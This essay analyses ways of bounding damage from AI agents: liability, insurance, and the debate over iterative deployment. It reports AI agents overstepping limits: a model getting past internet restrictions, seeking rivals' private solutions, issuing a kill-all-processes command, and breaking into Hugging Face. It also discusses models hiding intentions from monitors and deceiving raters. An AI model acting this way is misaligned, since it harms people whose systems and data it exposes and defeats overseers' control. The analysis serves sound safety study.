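Survey evidence suggests that many firms have not checked the limits they rely on. Cequence Security, which sells security software, commissioned a survey of 202 IT and security leaders. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94 per cent were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent had done the work to make that true. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, which appears to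 describe the same survey, adds that 47 per cent could not reliably list all the agents they had deployed, so they may have agents they don't know about and can't limit.

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53 per cent of organisations. In many cases the limit probably existed in a policy document but not in the software. In another alliance survey, of 418 professionals, 61 per cent of organisations that had suffered agent incidents had data exposed and 43 per cent had operations disrupted, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Restoring from backups can reverse much of the disruption, but it can't undo the exposure of data.

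Firms say they want safeguards before they give AI agents authority. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reports that 98 per cent of business leaders would let agents change live systems on their own, given the right safeguards, and that 59.5 per cent already run agents autonomously in production. Of the 3,235 leaders Deloitte surveyed, only 21 per cent said they had a mature system for governing agents. The samples differ, but if the 59.5 and 21 per cent figures held for the same firms, at least 38 per cent would be running autonomous agents without a mature governance system.

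Most of these surveys come from companies that sell security products or advice, and the surveys record what managers believe rather than what auditors found. Their main figures are about access and oversight, so they are weak evidence about spending caps, backups and staged release, which many firms may already use for ordinary software.

### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

A firm has less reason to set limits on its AI if it won't pay for the worst that could happen without them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, starts from the problem that nobody can collect compensation after a true catastrophe. He wants courts to award punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's actual loss, when a company's AI causes a smaller harm that shows the company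 had been risking a much larger one.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and they fall ill and sue. The company was lucky that a system willing to deceive people revealed this during a drug trial and not in something worse. Weil would give each patient punitive damages equal to

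*N × (patient's loss / total expected loss of all such victims) × (relatedness of this injury / average relatedness).*

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for, judged by what the company should have known when it trained or released the system. Relatedness measures how far precautions against the injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10 per cent.

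Suppose the system had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, a figure Weil used in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). At $10 million a life, roughly what US agencies use, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, so N is $1 billion. If 100 patients each lost $500,000, ordinary damages would total $50 million. Weil's formula would add $1 billion, or $10 million for each patient if their injuries were equally related to the disaster.

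Now suppose the company could have spent $300 million on a precaution that halved both the injuries and the chance of disaster. The precaution would save it $25 million in damages under the ordinary rule and $525 million under Weil's, so a company that cares only about money would take it only under Weil's rule. No regulator has to specify the precaution, and Weil considers this the main advantage of liability over detailed rules.

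Relatedness directs punitive damages to the cases that involve deception. If the system had deceived only 50 of the patients, and a simple arithmetic error had injured the other 50, each deceived patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages and the others would receive none. The company would have a strong reason to fix the deception rather than the arithmetic.

American courts could not do this under current law. Weil accepts that punitive damages now require malice or recklessness. Calandrillo (2012) adds that, under Supreme Court rulings, punitive damages should normally be less than ten times the victim's compensation, and juries may not count harm to people outside the case. Weil's award is 20 times the compensation and depends on a million deaths that never happened. With a limit of nine times the compensation, the precaution would save the company only $250 million, so the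 company would skip it.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also doubts that courts could estimate such risks consistently, and thinks companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because a company responds to the damages it expects. But this reply is weaker when the company might be unable to pay. Suppose the correct award is $1 billion, and a jury is equally likely to award nothing or $2 billion. The average award would be correct, but a company with $1 billion in assets would expect to pay only $500 million.

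The same problem appears when warnings are rare, because the rarer they are, the larger the award must be and the more likely it is to be uncollectable. If only one risky release in ten injures anyone, the company would have to pay $10 billion in that one case to face $1 billion on average. Weil's formula produces this figure because it divides by expected losses, but he puts the most that current insurance policies cover at about $10 billion.

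Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that some disasters might come with no warning. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that companies might eliminate the warnings without much reducing the danger. The company in his example could stop using its system for clinical trials, which would end the injuries and lawsuits but leave an equally deceptive system in its other products. He relies on the relatedness term to prevent this, but courts would have to estimate that term correctly.

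Lawmakers have so far moved away from liability. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that California's 2025 law on advanced AI limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, as Riedenstein notes.

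### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require companies to insure against harm they could not pay for themselves. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil also supports this, with requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

The firm with $100 million in assets and a 1 per cent annual chance of doing $1 billion of harm skipped a $2 million precaution because it would have saved the firm only $0.5 million. If the law made the firm insure for the full $1 billion, an accurate premium would be $10 million a year without the precaution and $5 million with it, before the insurer's own costs. The firm would buy the precaution if doing so cut its premium by more than 20 per cent. Discounts of about that size exist. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that good security earns up to 25 per cent off cyber insurance, and that premiums for nuclear plants differ by up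 to about 40 per cent depending on engineers' safety reports. Compulsory cover would also remove products that cost society more than they earn, because their sellers could not afford the premiums.

Insurers could also act as private regulators by refusing to cover firms that take too little care. The report by Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for insurers and AI companies, lists what an insurer should check before covering an agent, including rate limits, access controls, evidence that the firm can roll back a change, and a system for reporting near misses. Insurers would also pay testers to attack the agent and find the worst it could do, such as sending money when tricked. Insurers did something similar in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment. Its mark became a test of whether a product was insurable.

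Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurance is a better but discouraging comparison. Firms did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data. Insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires that missed how safeguards worked in practice. They set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a firm that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers that asked harder questions risked losing customers to competitors. Insurers also brought in lawyers, who sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had failed because the information might help someone sue. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers mostly limited their customers' liability and did little to reduce the risk.

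Riedenstein, by contrast, credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) a standard precaution. Both accounts are plausible, since insurers can demand a safeguard more easily than they can judge how well a firm uses it. So they may be fairly good at making firms install a spending cap and much worse at judging whether an AI system will behave well in an untested situation.

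Trout thinks insurers would do better with a narrow mandate than a broad one. The mandate would cover only catastrophic risks at a few major developers and encourage them to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they owned together. It would bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Because its customers could not leave for a rival, such an insurer could inspect them closely, as the nuclear industry's inspection body does. Its members would be competitors, though, which the nuclear utilities mostly were not.

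Compulsory insurance also depends on liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), submitted to a California working group, argues that insurance would probably not work without liability. If victims can't win damages, a liability insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to reduce the harm.

### The government as insurer of last resort

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could, with difficulty, cover disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For anything much larger, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, they expect governments to provide most of the money.

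Trout's proposal in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* would require developers of the largest models to buy this protection from the government. They would pay a fee before each training run, based on the computing power used and experts' estimates of the risk. For a one in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, an accurate fee would be $1 billion, the same as Weil's punitive damages. But the developer would pay even if no smaller accident revealed the danger, so the scheme could work for disasters that come without warning.

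Developers know the most about their models but want low fees, so Trout would also survey independent experts and reward honesty with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more when their answer proves more common than the group predicted. If 30 per cent of experts put the risk at one in 10,000, but the group had expected only 10 per cent to say so, everyone who gave that answer would earn a bonus. An expert who expects most of the others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too.

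The fees would help fund safety research, with larger grants for projects that several developers supported. Under the usual formula, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get no extra money. This rewards research that benefits the whole industry.

The survey can encourage experts to answer honestly, but experts who have never seen a catastrophe of this kind may all still be wrong. Weil's juries would have the same difficulty. Trout accepts that both the survey method and the funding formula need more testing.

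Existing government schemes are much cruder. According to Trout, the fee American nuclear operators paid for government protection was proportional to a plant's maximum power, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one with the same reactor. The federal terrorism backstop is a straight subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has made those it protects less careful. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) similarly warns that state-backed compensation for AI harms could let companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses, and could lead countries to compete to offer the weakest rules.

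Trout answers that the public already bears those losses. No government can credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help, so a developer gets this protection free unless the government charges for it. This is a good argument for charging an accurate fee, but a poor one for a free or flat-rate backstop.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) also defends a cap on developers' liability. He reasons that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap does no harm if it is well above those assets and the company must insure up to it. Suppose the law capped the $100 million firm's liability at $500 million and required it to insure for that amount. An accurate premium would be $5 million a year, and the $2 million precaution would halve it, so the firm would buy the precaution. Victims could also collect up to $500 million instead of $100 million.

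The cap does weaken the incentive for companies that could have paid more. Trout suggested that raising it much above $200 billion would make developers less active but no more careful. Some AI developers now belong to companies with net assets in the hundreds of billions, so by his test a $200 billion cap may be too low for them. He also notes that even governments would be unable to pay the damages if a disaster threatened human survival.

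### Whose loss has a ceiling?

Suppose an AI agent sets drug doses at ten hospitals owned by one company, and a faulty update poisons 500 patients before anyone stops it. Insurance with a $1 million deductible might keep the company's loss close to $1 million. A cap could limit what the insurer owed, and a government backstop could pay the rest. The company, its insurer and its competitors would all survive to learn from the accident, but 500 patients would still have been poisoned, some of them fatally.

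If the company had installed the update at one hospital first, about 50 patients would have been poisoned instead. If its software had refused any dose above a safe maximum, there might have been none. Damages and premiums can protect patients only by persuading the company to set such limits before the fault occurs. An insurer protects them if it makes the maximum dose a condition of cover, but if it only charges more when the limit is missing, the company may decide to pay the higher premium and operate without the limit.

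## Does the case for iterative deployment assume bounded damage?

A hospital network might try new dosing software at one hospital before installing it at the rest. Some AI developers apply the same reasoning to whole generations of AI. Supporters of this approach, called iterative deployment, claim that it is safer than holding each system back until its makers have proved it harmless.

### The argument in five premises

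The main versions of the argument share most of these premises:

1. Nobody can foresee every way in which a new system will fail, so tests before release miss some faults.
2. Real use reveals many of the faults that tests miss.
3. Lessons from one system also apply to the next, because the two are similar.
4. Developers and governments act on those lessons before a much more capable system arrives.
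5. No failure along the way does so much damage that people can't recover and try again.

The last premise is bounded damage. Someone could accept the other four and still lose everything to the first serious fault.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for iterative deployment in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means preventing dangers in advance, with resilience, which means coping with dangers as they appear and learning to recover. A regulator practices anticipation when it forbids a drug until its maker has proved it safe. Wildavsky thought modern societies spent too much on anticipation, because nobody could tell which of the many imagined dangers were real, and money spent on the wrong ones was not available when an unexpected one arrived. Forbidding new things also keeps in place old hazards that they might have reduced.

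Wildavsky stated the bound openly as an exception, agreeing that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had described a society so precarious that the slightest error could cause catastrophe, and wrote that it would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". In a letter titled *Trial Without Error* (1979), Wildavsky denied that the Three Mile Island accident earlier that year refuted his view. The accident was a weak test of his exception, since it did little measurable harm to the public.

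He also relied on an implicit bound on damage. He argued that richer societies are safer because they have spare resources to absorb a shock, and compared the Los Angeles earthquake of 1971, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one that killed thousands in Managua, Nicaragua, the next year. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on a personal blog, points out that this kind of resilience needs a functioning society, with markets that pass on information and institutions that keep a record of what went wrong. A failure that destroyed those markets and institutions would stop society from learning.

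OpenAI made bounded damage central to its case for iterative deployment in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). The company uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wanted to learn from deploying less powerful versions to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations, and to let people decide how to use AI while the stakes were still relatively low. It promised to change its plans significantly if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits, but gave no measure for deciding when that had happened.

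OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, so it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and favours release because it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The bound on damage is explicit for systems whose risks become unacceptable, which OpenAI might release only to trusted users, confine to a restricted setting, or keep private while releasing what they had developed. For ordinary releases, the bound is implied by the company's assumption that a steady series of systems gives people time to adapt.

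Narayanan and Kapoor mostly imply that damage per incident is bounded. They explain that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how much larger each round of driving could be than the last. They also describe an early Bing chatbot that misbehaved in long conversations its developers had not expected, and call it fortunate that the uses in such cases were not highly consequential. They expect regulation and caution to keep AI's spread slow where mistakes have serious consequences. But they think the risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, so this part of their case does not bound the damage from laboratory tests, such as the one in which agents broke into Hugging Face.

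Wildavsky assumed that most errors are small, whereas OpenAI hopes to keep them small by taking small steps, as an engineer might drive one lorry over a new bridge before sending ten. But a developer chooses only how many people use a new model, and may not know what the model can do until after training it. Even a release to ten people could therefore be a large step in capability.

### A model that would not give up

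OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an unusually detailed example of the argument in practice. The company had built a model that could work alone on a problem for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

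In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to the company's internal chat. Instead, it followed the contest's rules, which asked entrants to post publicly, and got past restrictions that should have kept it off the public internet. On another task, it tried to obtain successful solutions that other systems had submitted privately.

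OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and credited the whole improvement to its limited, monitored deployment of the model.

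The case supports the argument's claims about learning. Existing tests had missed these behaviours, staff discovered them through use, and OpenAI found that improving performance on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in practice. These are OpenAI's own findings, though, and nobody outside the company has checked them.

The bound on damage partly failed. Staff quickly closed the model's public post, but other contestants had already seen its method, and that could not be undone. Six later record-setting entries cite the post, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model produced one entry that drew on it. The leak did no obvious harm because it revealed a faster way to train a small language model, but a leak of customers' medical records would have been just as permanent.

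One action that OpenAI graded as low severity also seems to have been harmless by luck. The model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access. If staff had run 300 long sessions in that time, the rate of serious breaches could still be as high as 1 per cent of sessions, by the rule of three. The monitoring also covered only part of the company's activity. OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, a week after agents in its cyber test had broken into Hugging Face. That test ran with some safeguards switched off, so it doesn't contradict the claim about staff use, but the lessons from staff use had not protected outsiders from the test.

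### Faults that nobody sees

A failure that does little damage can still teach nothing if people don't notice it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth accepts that trial and error works well in most technical fields. If it also works for alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), he expects people to fix the problems and survive, so he thinks safety researchers should concentrate on cases where it fails.

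Wentworth's simplest example is a software manager who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages. The developers stop the program from reporting its errors, so the manager sees fewer of them while customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks a standard way of training AI has the same flaw. Developers ask people to rate a model's behaviour and train the model towards high ratings, which removes faults the raters notice and favours faults they overlook. In one experiment, a system learned to hold its robot hand in front of a ball so that a human observer would think it had grasped it.

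Other faults escape notice because nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for people's garages. The generator works perfectly, but nobody asked whether it could be turned into a bomb, and its owners discover that this is easy only after it has spread. A test of leaded petrol would have had to run for decades at large scale before the harm appeared.

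In the discussion under his essay, Wentworth argued that customers find problems and companies have a reason to fix them without any help from safety researchers, which is close to the case for market correction. He concludes that the remaining danger lies in problems this process misses. A commenter objected that he was treating trial and error as if it either works or fails, when it can work to different degrees and research can improve it. OpenAI's long-horizon model fits the objection fairly well, since staff found some faults that ordinary testing had missed, though this case doesn't show how many they did not find.

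### When continuous progress is fast

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Its *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which speaks only for its author, mainly objects to the word "continuous". In forecasting, progress is continuous if it follows the existing trend, and a smooth trend can be extremely fast. OpenAI itself expects AGI's effects to begin within a few years and to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s.

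Suppose AI capabilities double every four months, and developers need a year to notice a fault, understand it and test a repair. By the time the repair is ready, the newest system is eight times as capable as the one that failed. What developers learned from the fault may still apply to the newer system, but steady growth alone doesn't guarantee that.

The essay also objects to OpenAI's principle of "embracing uncertainty", arguing that scientists have no duty to run an experiment with a reasonable chance of killing everyone to find out what happens. It calls on the company to show that its plan is safe before going ahead. It particularly questions the assumption that more capable AI will help control still more capable AI, since a system strong enough to help might also be strong enough to cause the disaster.

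This would be a poor reason to withhold a refund chatbot, whose worst failure a company can estimate, but it is a strong reason for caution when nobody can estimate a system's worst failure. OpenAI's texts apply the same principle to both kinds of product, but a good record with the first kind does not support releasing the second.

### The last test comes without a second chance

Yudkowsky pushes the objection furthest. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he argues that experiments on today's systems won't teach us enough about superintelligence, though he denies the common reading that they teach us nothing.

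NASA's Mars Observer probe is his example of learning that fell short. Its engineers knew the physics, had earlier missions to learn from and tested as much as they could on Earth. They lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars in 1993. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked and collected during eleven months in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. The probe would probably have failed sooner without the earlier lessons, but its first long flight still differed from every test.

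Yudkowsky thinks the gap is far wider for AI, because people can safely experiment only on systems that could not kill everyone if they tried. A more powerful system might recognise that it could succeed and behave differently as a result. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to learn whether you can trust them with a billion, when a person who intends to steal the billion has every reason to repay the ten.

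Even a long clean record is weak evidence here, because a system may misbehave only when it expects to succeed. In that case, ten million clean trials without a real opportunity to misbehave would reveal very little about the first trial with one. The rule of three doesn't account for this, because it assumes that each trial has the same chance of failure and therefore that more trials always tell us more.

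### Many chances or one?

Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, criticises the book for drawing a sharp line between today's AI and superintelligence. He argues that capabilities have so far grown continuously, and that different skills pass human level at different times. He adds that society benefits from each generation of AI, because people use it for defence and for research into controlling AI.

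He does not expect AI to be safe by default. He thinks current alignment methods will not scale and that developers could fail. But he expects developers to fail many times, each failure larger than the last, well before an AI could cause extinction. By the time one could, they would have had many chances to learn from those failures and missed them all.

In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that even if there is a smooth progression from failures people can observe to failures that kill the observers, lessons from the first kind must still carry over to the second. Barak accepted that AI systems deeply embedded in society's infrastructure could do unlimited damage if they all turned malicious together. But he thought it very unlikely that they would hide such intentions perfectly through every earlier generation while still making mistakes at everything else.

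Running many copies helps his case. If each copy of a model had a one in 1,000 chance of giving itself away, 3,000 copies would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one warning. But this assumes the copies behave independently, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack mostly did not. If one copy can hide its intentions, the others probably can too.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described how the warnings might stop. In his example, weak systems that plot against their developers get caught, systems above some level of ability can reliably avoid detection, and a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Developers would see failures grow for several generations and then see none for several more. They might conclude that their repairs had worked, and the record would give them no evidence otherwise. He called this example relatively pessimistic but not totally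 implausible.

Other researchers reply that people can learn a great deal from experiments before any critical attempt. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the idea that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, commented on Yudkowsky's essay that each level of capability carries some risk of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can reduce this risk substantially. The size of the reduction depends on how long researchers have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the later ones.

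Yudkowsky and these critics therefore agree that people can learn something from experiments, and that a sufficiently capable AI would leave no second chance if it went badly wrong. They still disagree about how much of that learning carries over and how many survivable failures come first.

### How much must carry over?

Suppose developers reach a critical attempt with ten safeguards, each with a 90 per cent chance of working as well as it did on weaker systems. If the safeguards fail independently and safety needs all ten, the chance of success is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 per cent. If they fail independently and any one of them would prevent the disaster, success is almost certain. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance of success is 90 per cent, the same as with a single safeguard.

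OpenAI is relying on something like the favourable case, since it layers its defences so that an incident would require all of them to fail. Yudkowsky expects the safeguards to share weaknesses. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning and a reviewer who checks its actions may both fail if the model knows what they are looking for.

The faster failures grow, the fewer chances developers get to learn from them. Suppose the worst failure of the first generation costs $1 million, society can't recover from one that costs $1 trillion, and a new generation appears every six months.

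| Growth of the worst failure with each generation | Survivable failures first | Time from the first failure to the $1 trillion one |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 6 | 3 years |
| Hundredfold | 3 | 18 months |
| Thousandfold | 2 | 1 year |

All three rows describe steady growth, as Barak expects, but two warnings in a year leave little time to learn. In Moffatt's small claim against Air Canada, fifteen months passed between the bad advice and the order to pay.

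Failures may also grow unevenly in size. If losses follow a power law with exponent α, the chance that a new record loss is at least ten times the old record is 10 to the power of −α. With an exponent of 2, one new record in a hundred is that large. With the exponent of 0.5 to 0.6 that Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette found for nuclear accidents after Three Mile Island, between a quarter and a third are. Nobody has a reliable exponent for AI, so there is little statistical support so far for expecting failures to grow smoothly.

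The events of 2026 give Barak some support. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents caused increasingly serious failures. Somebody noticed most of them at the time, and no catastrophe followed. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, told Barak that he did not expect an AI to scheme against its developer, take over its data centre and cause more trouble before being caught, at least not before the first AI that could succeed. He said that if he expected such cases repeatedly, he would think developers had several chances to learn. In July 2026 agents took control of parts of OpenAI's systems, and the company stopped them.

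The resemblance is limited, because those agents were looking for clues to a test score and seem to have had no plan to keep power. They also set off alarms, so their behavior is no evidence about systems that could avoid them. OpenAI did not respond adequately to the early warnings, as Barak had allowed might happen when he wrote that people might "explain away" the failures.

### The pauses of 2026

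OpenAI's next response was larger. It paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company also held off until 28 August on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding success. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cyber tests with outside evaluators and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

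In September OpenAI paused work again, this time on the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traced the decision to an agent in training that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

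Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had also dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

The training pauses apply the argument for iterative deployment. Each followed an incident, and OpenAI intended to fix the fault and continue, as it had with its long-horizon model. Like the argument, the pauses depend on damage being bounded, because a company can pause after an incident only if the incident leaves it able to do so.

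Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to what Wildavsky called anticipation. OpenAI acted on a test result before any customer could be harmed, and gave up whatever it might have learned from public use. This is consistent with its 2023 promise to change its plans when the risks outgrew the benefits. *How we think about safety and alignment* is harder to reconcile with the decision, because it holds that deployment helps safety when progress is continuous. If the report is right, OpenAI decided that this deployment would not help safety.

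OpenAI took an intermediate course with GPT-6 Astra, which it did release in September. Only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). OpenAI had said it might use this kind of release to trusted users for riskier systems. It limits who can misuse the model, but the July breach involved no outside user.

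Holding back a model has drawbacks, as Wildavsky would have insisted. If a company shelves a model, nobody will discover through use the faults that tests missed. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable AI could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. A short pause by one company is far from drastic, but a long one would delay benefits as well as failures.

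A pause by one company also limits only that company's failures. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development without adequate safeguards in cases where it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. By September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. If the companies fail to coordinate, the least cautious of them will decide how large the next failure can be.
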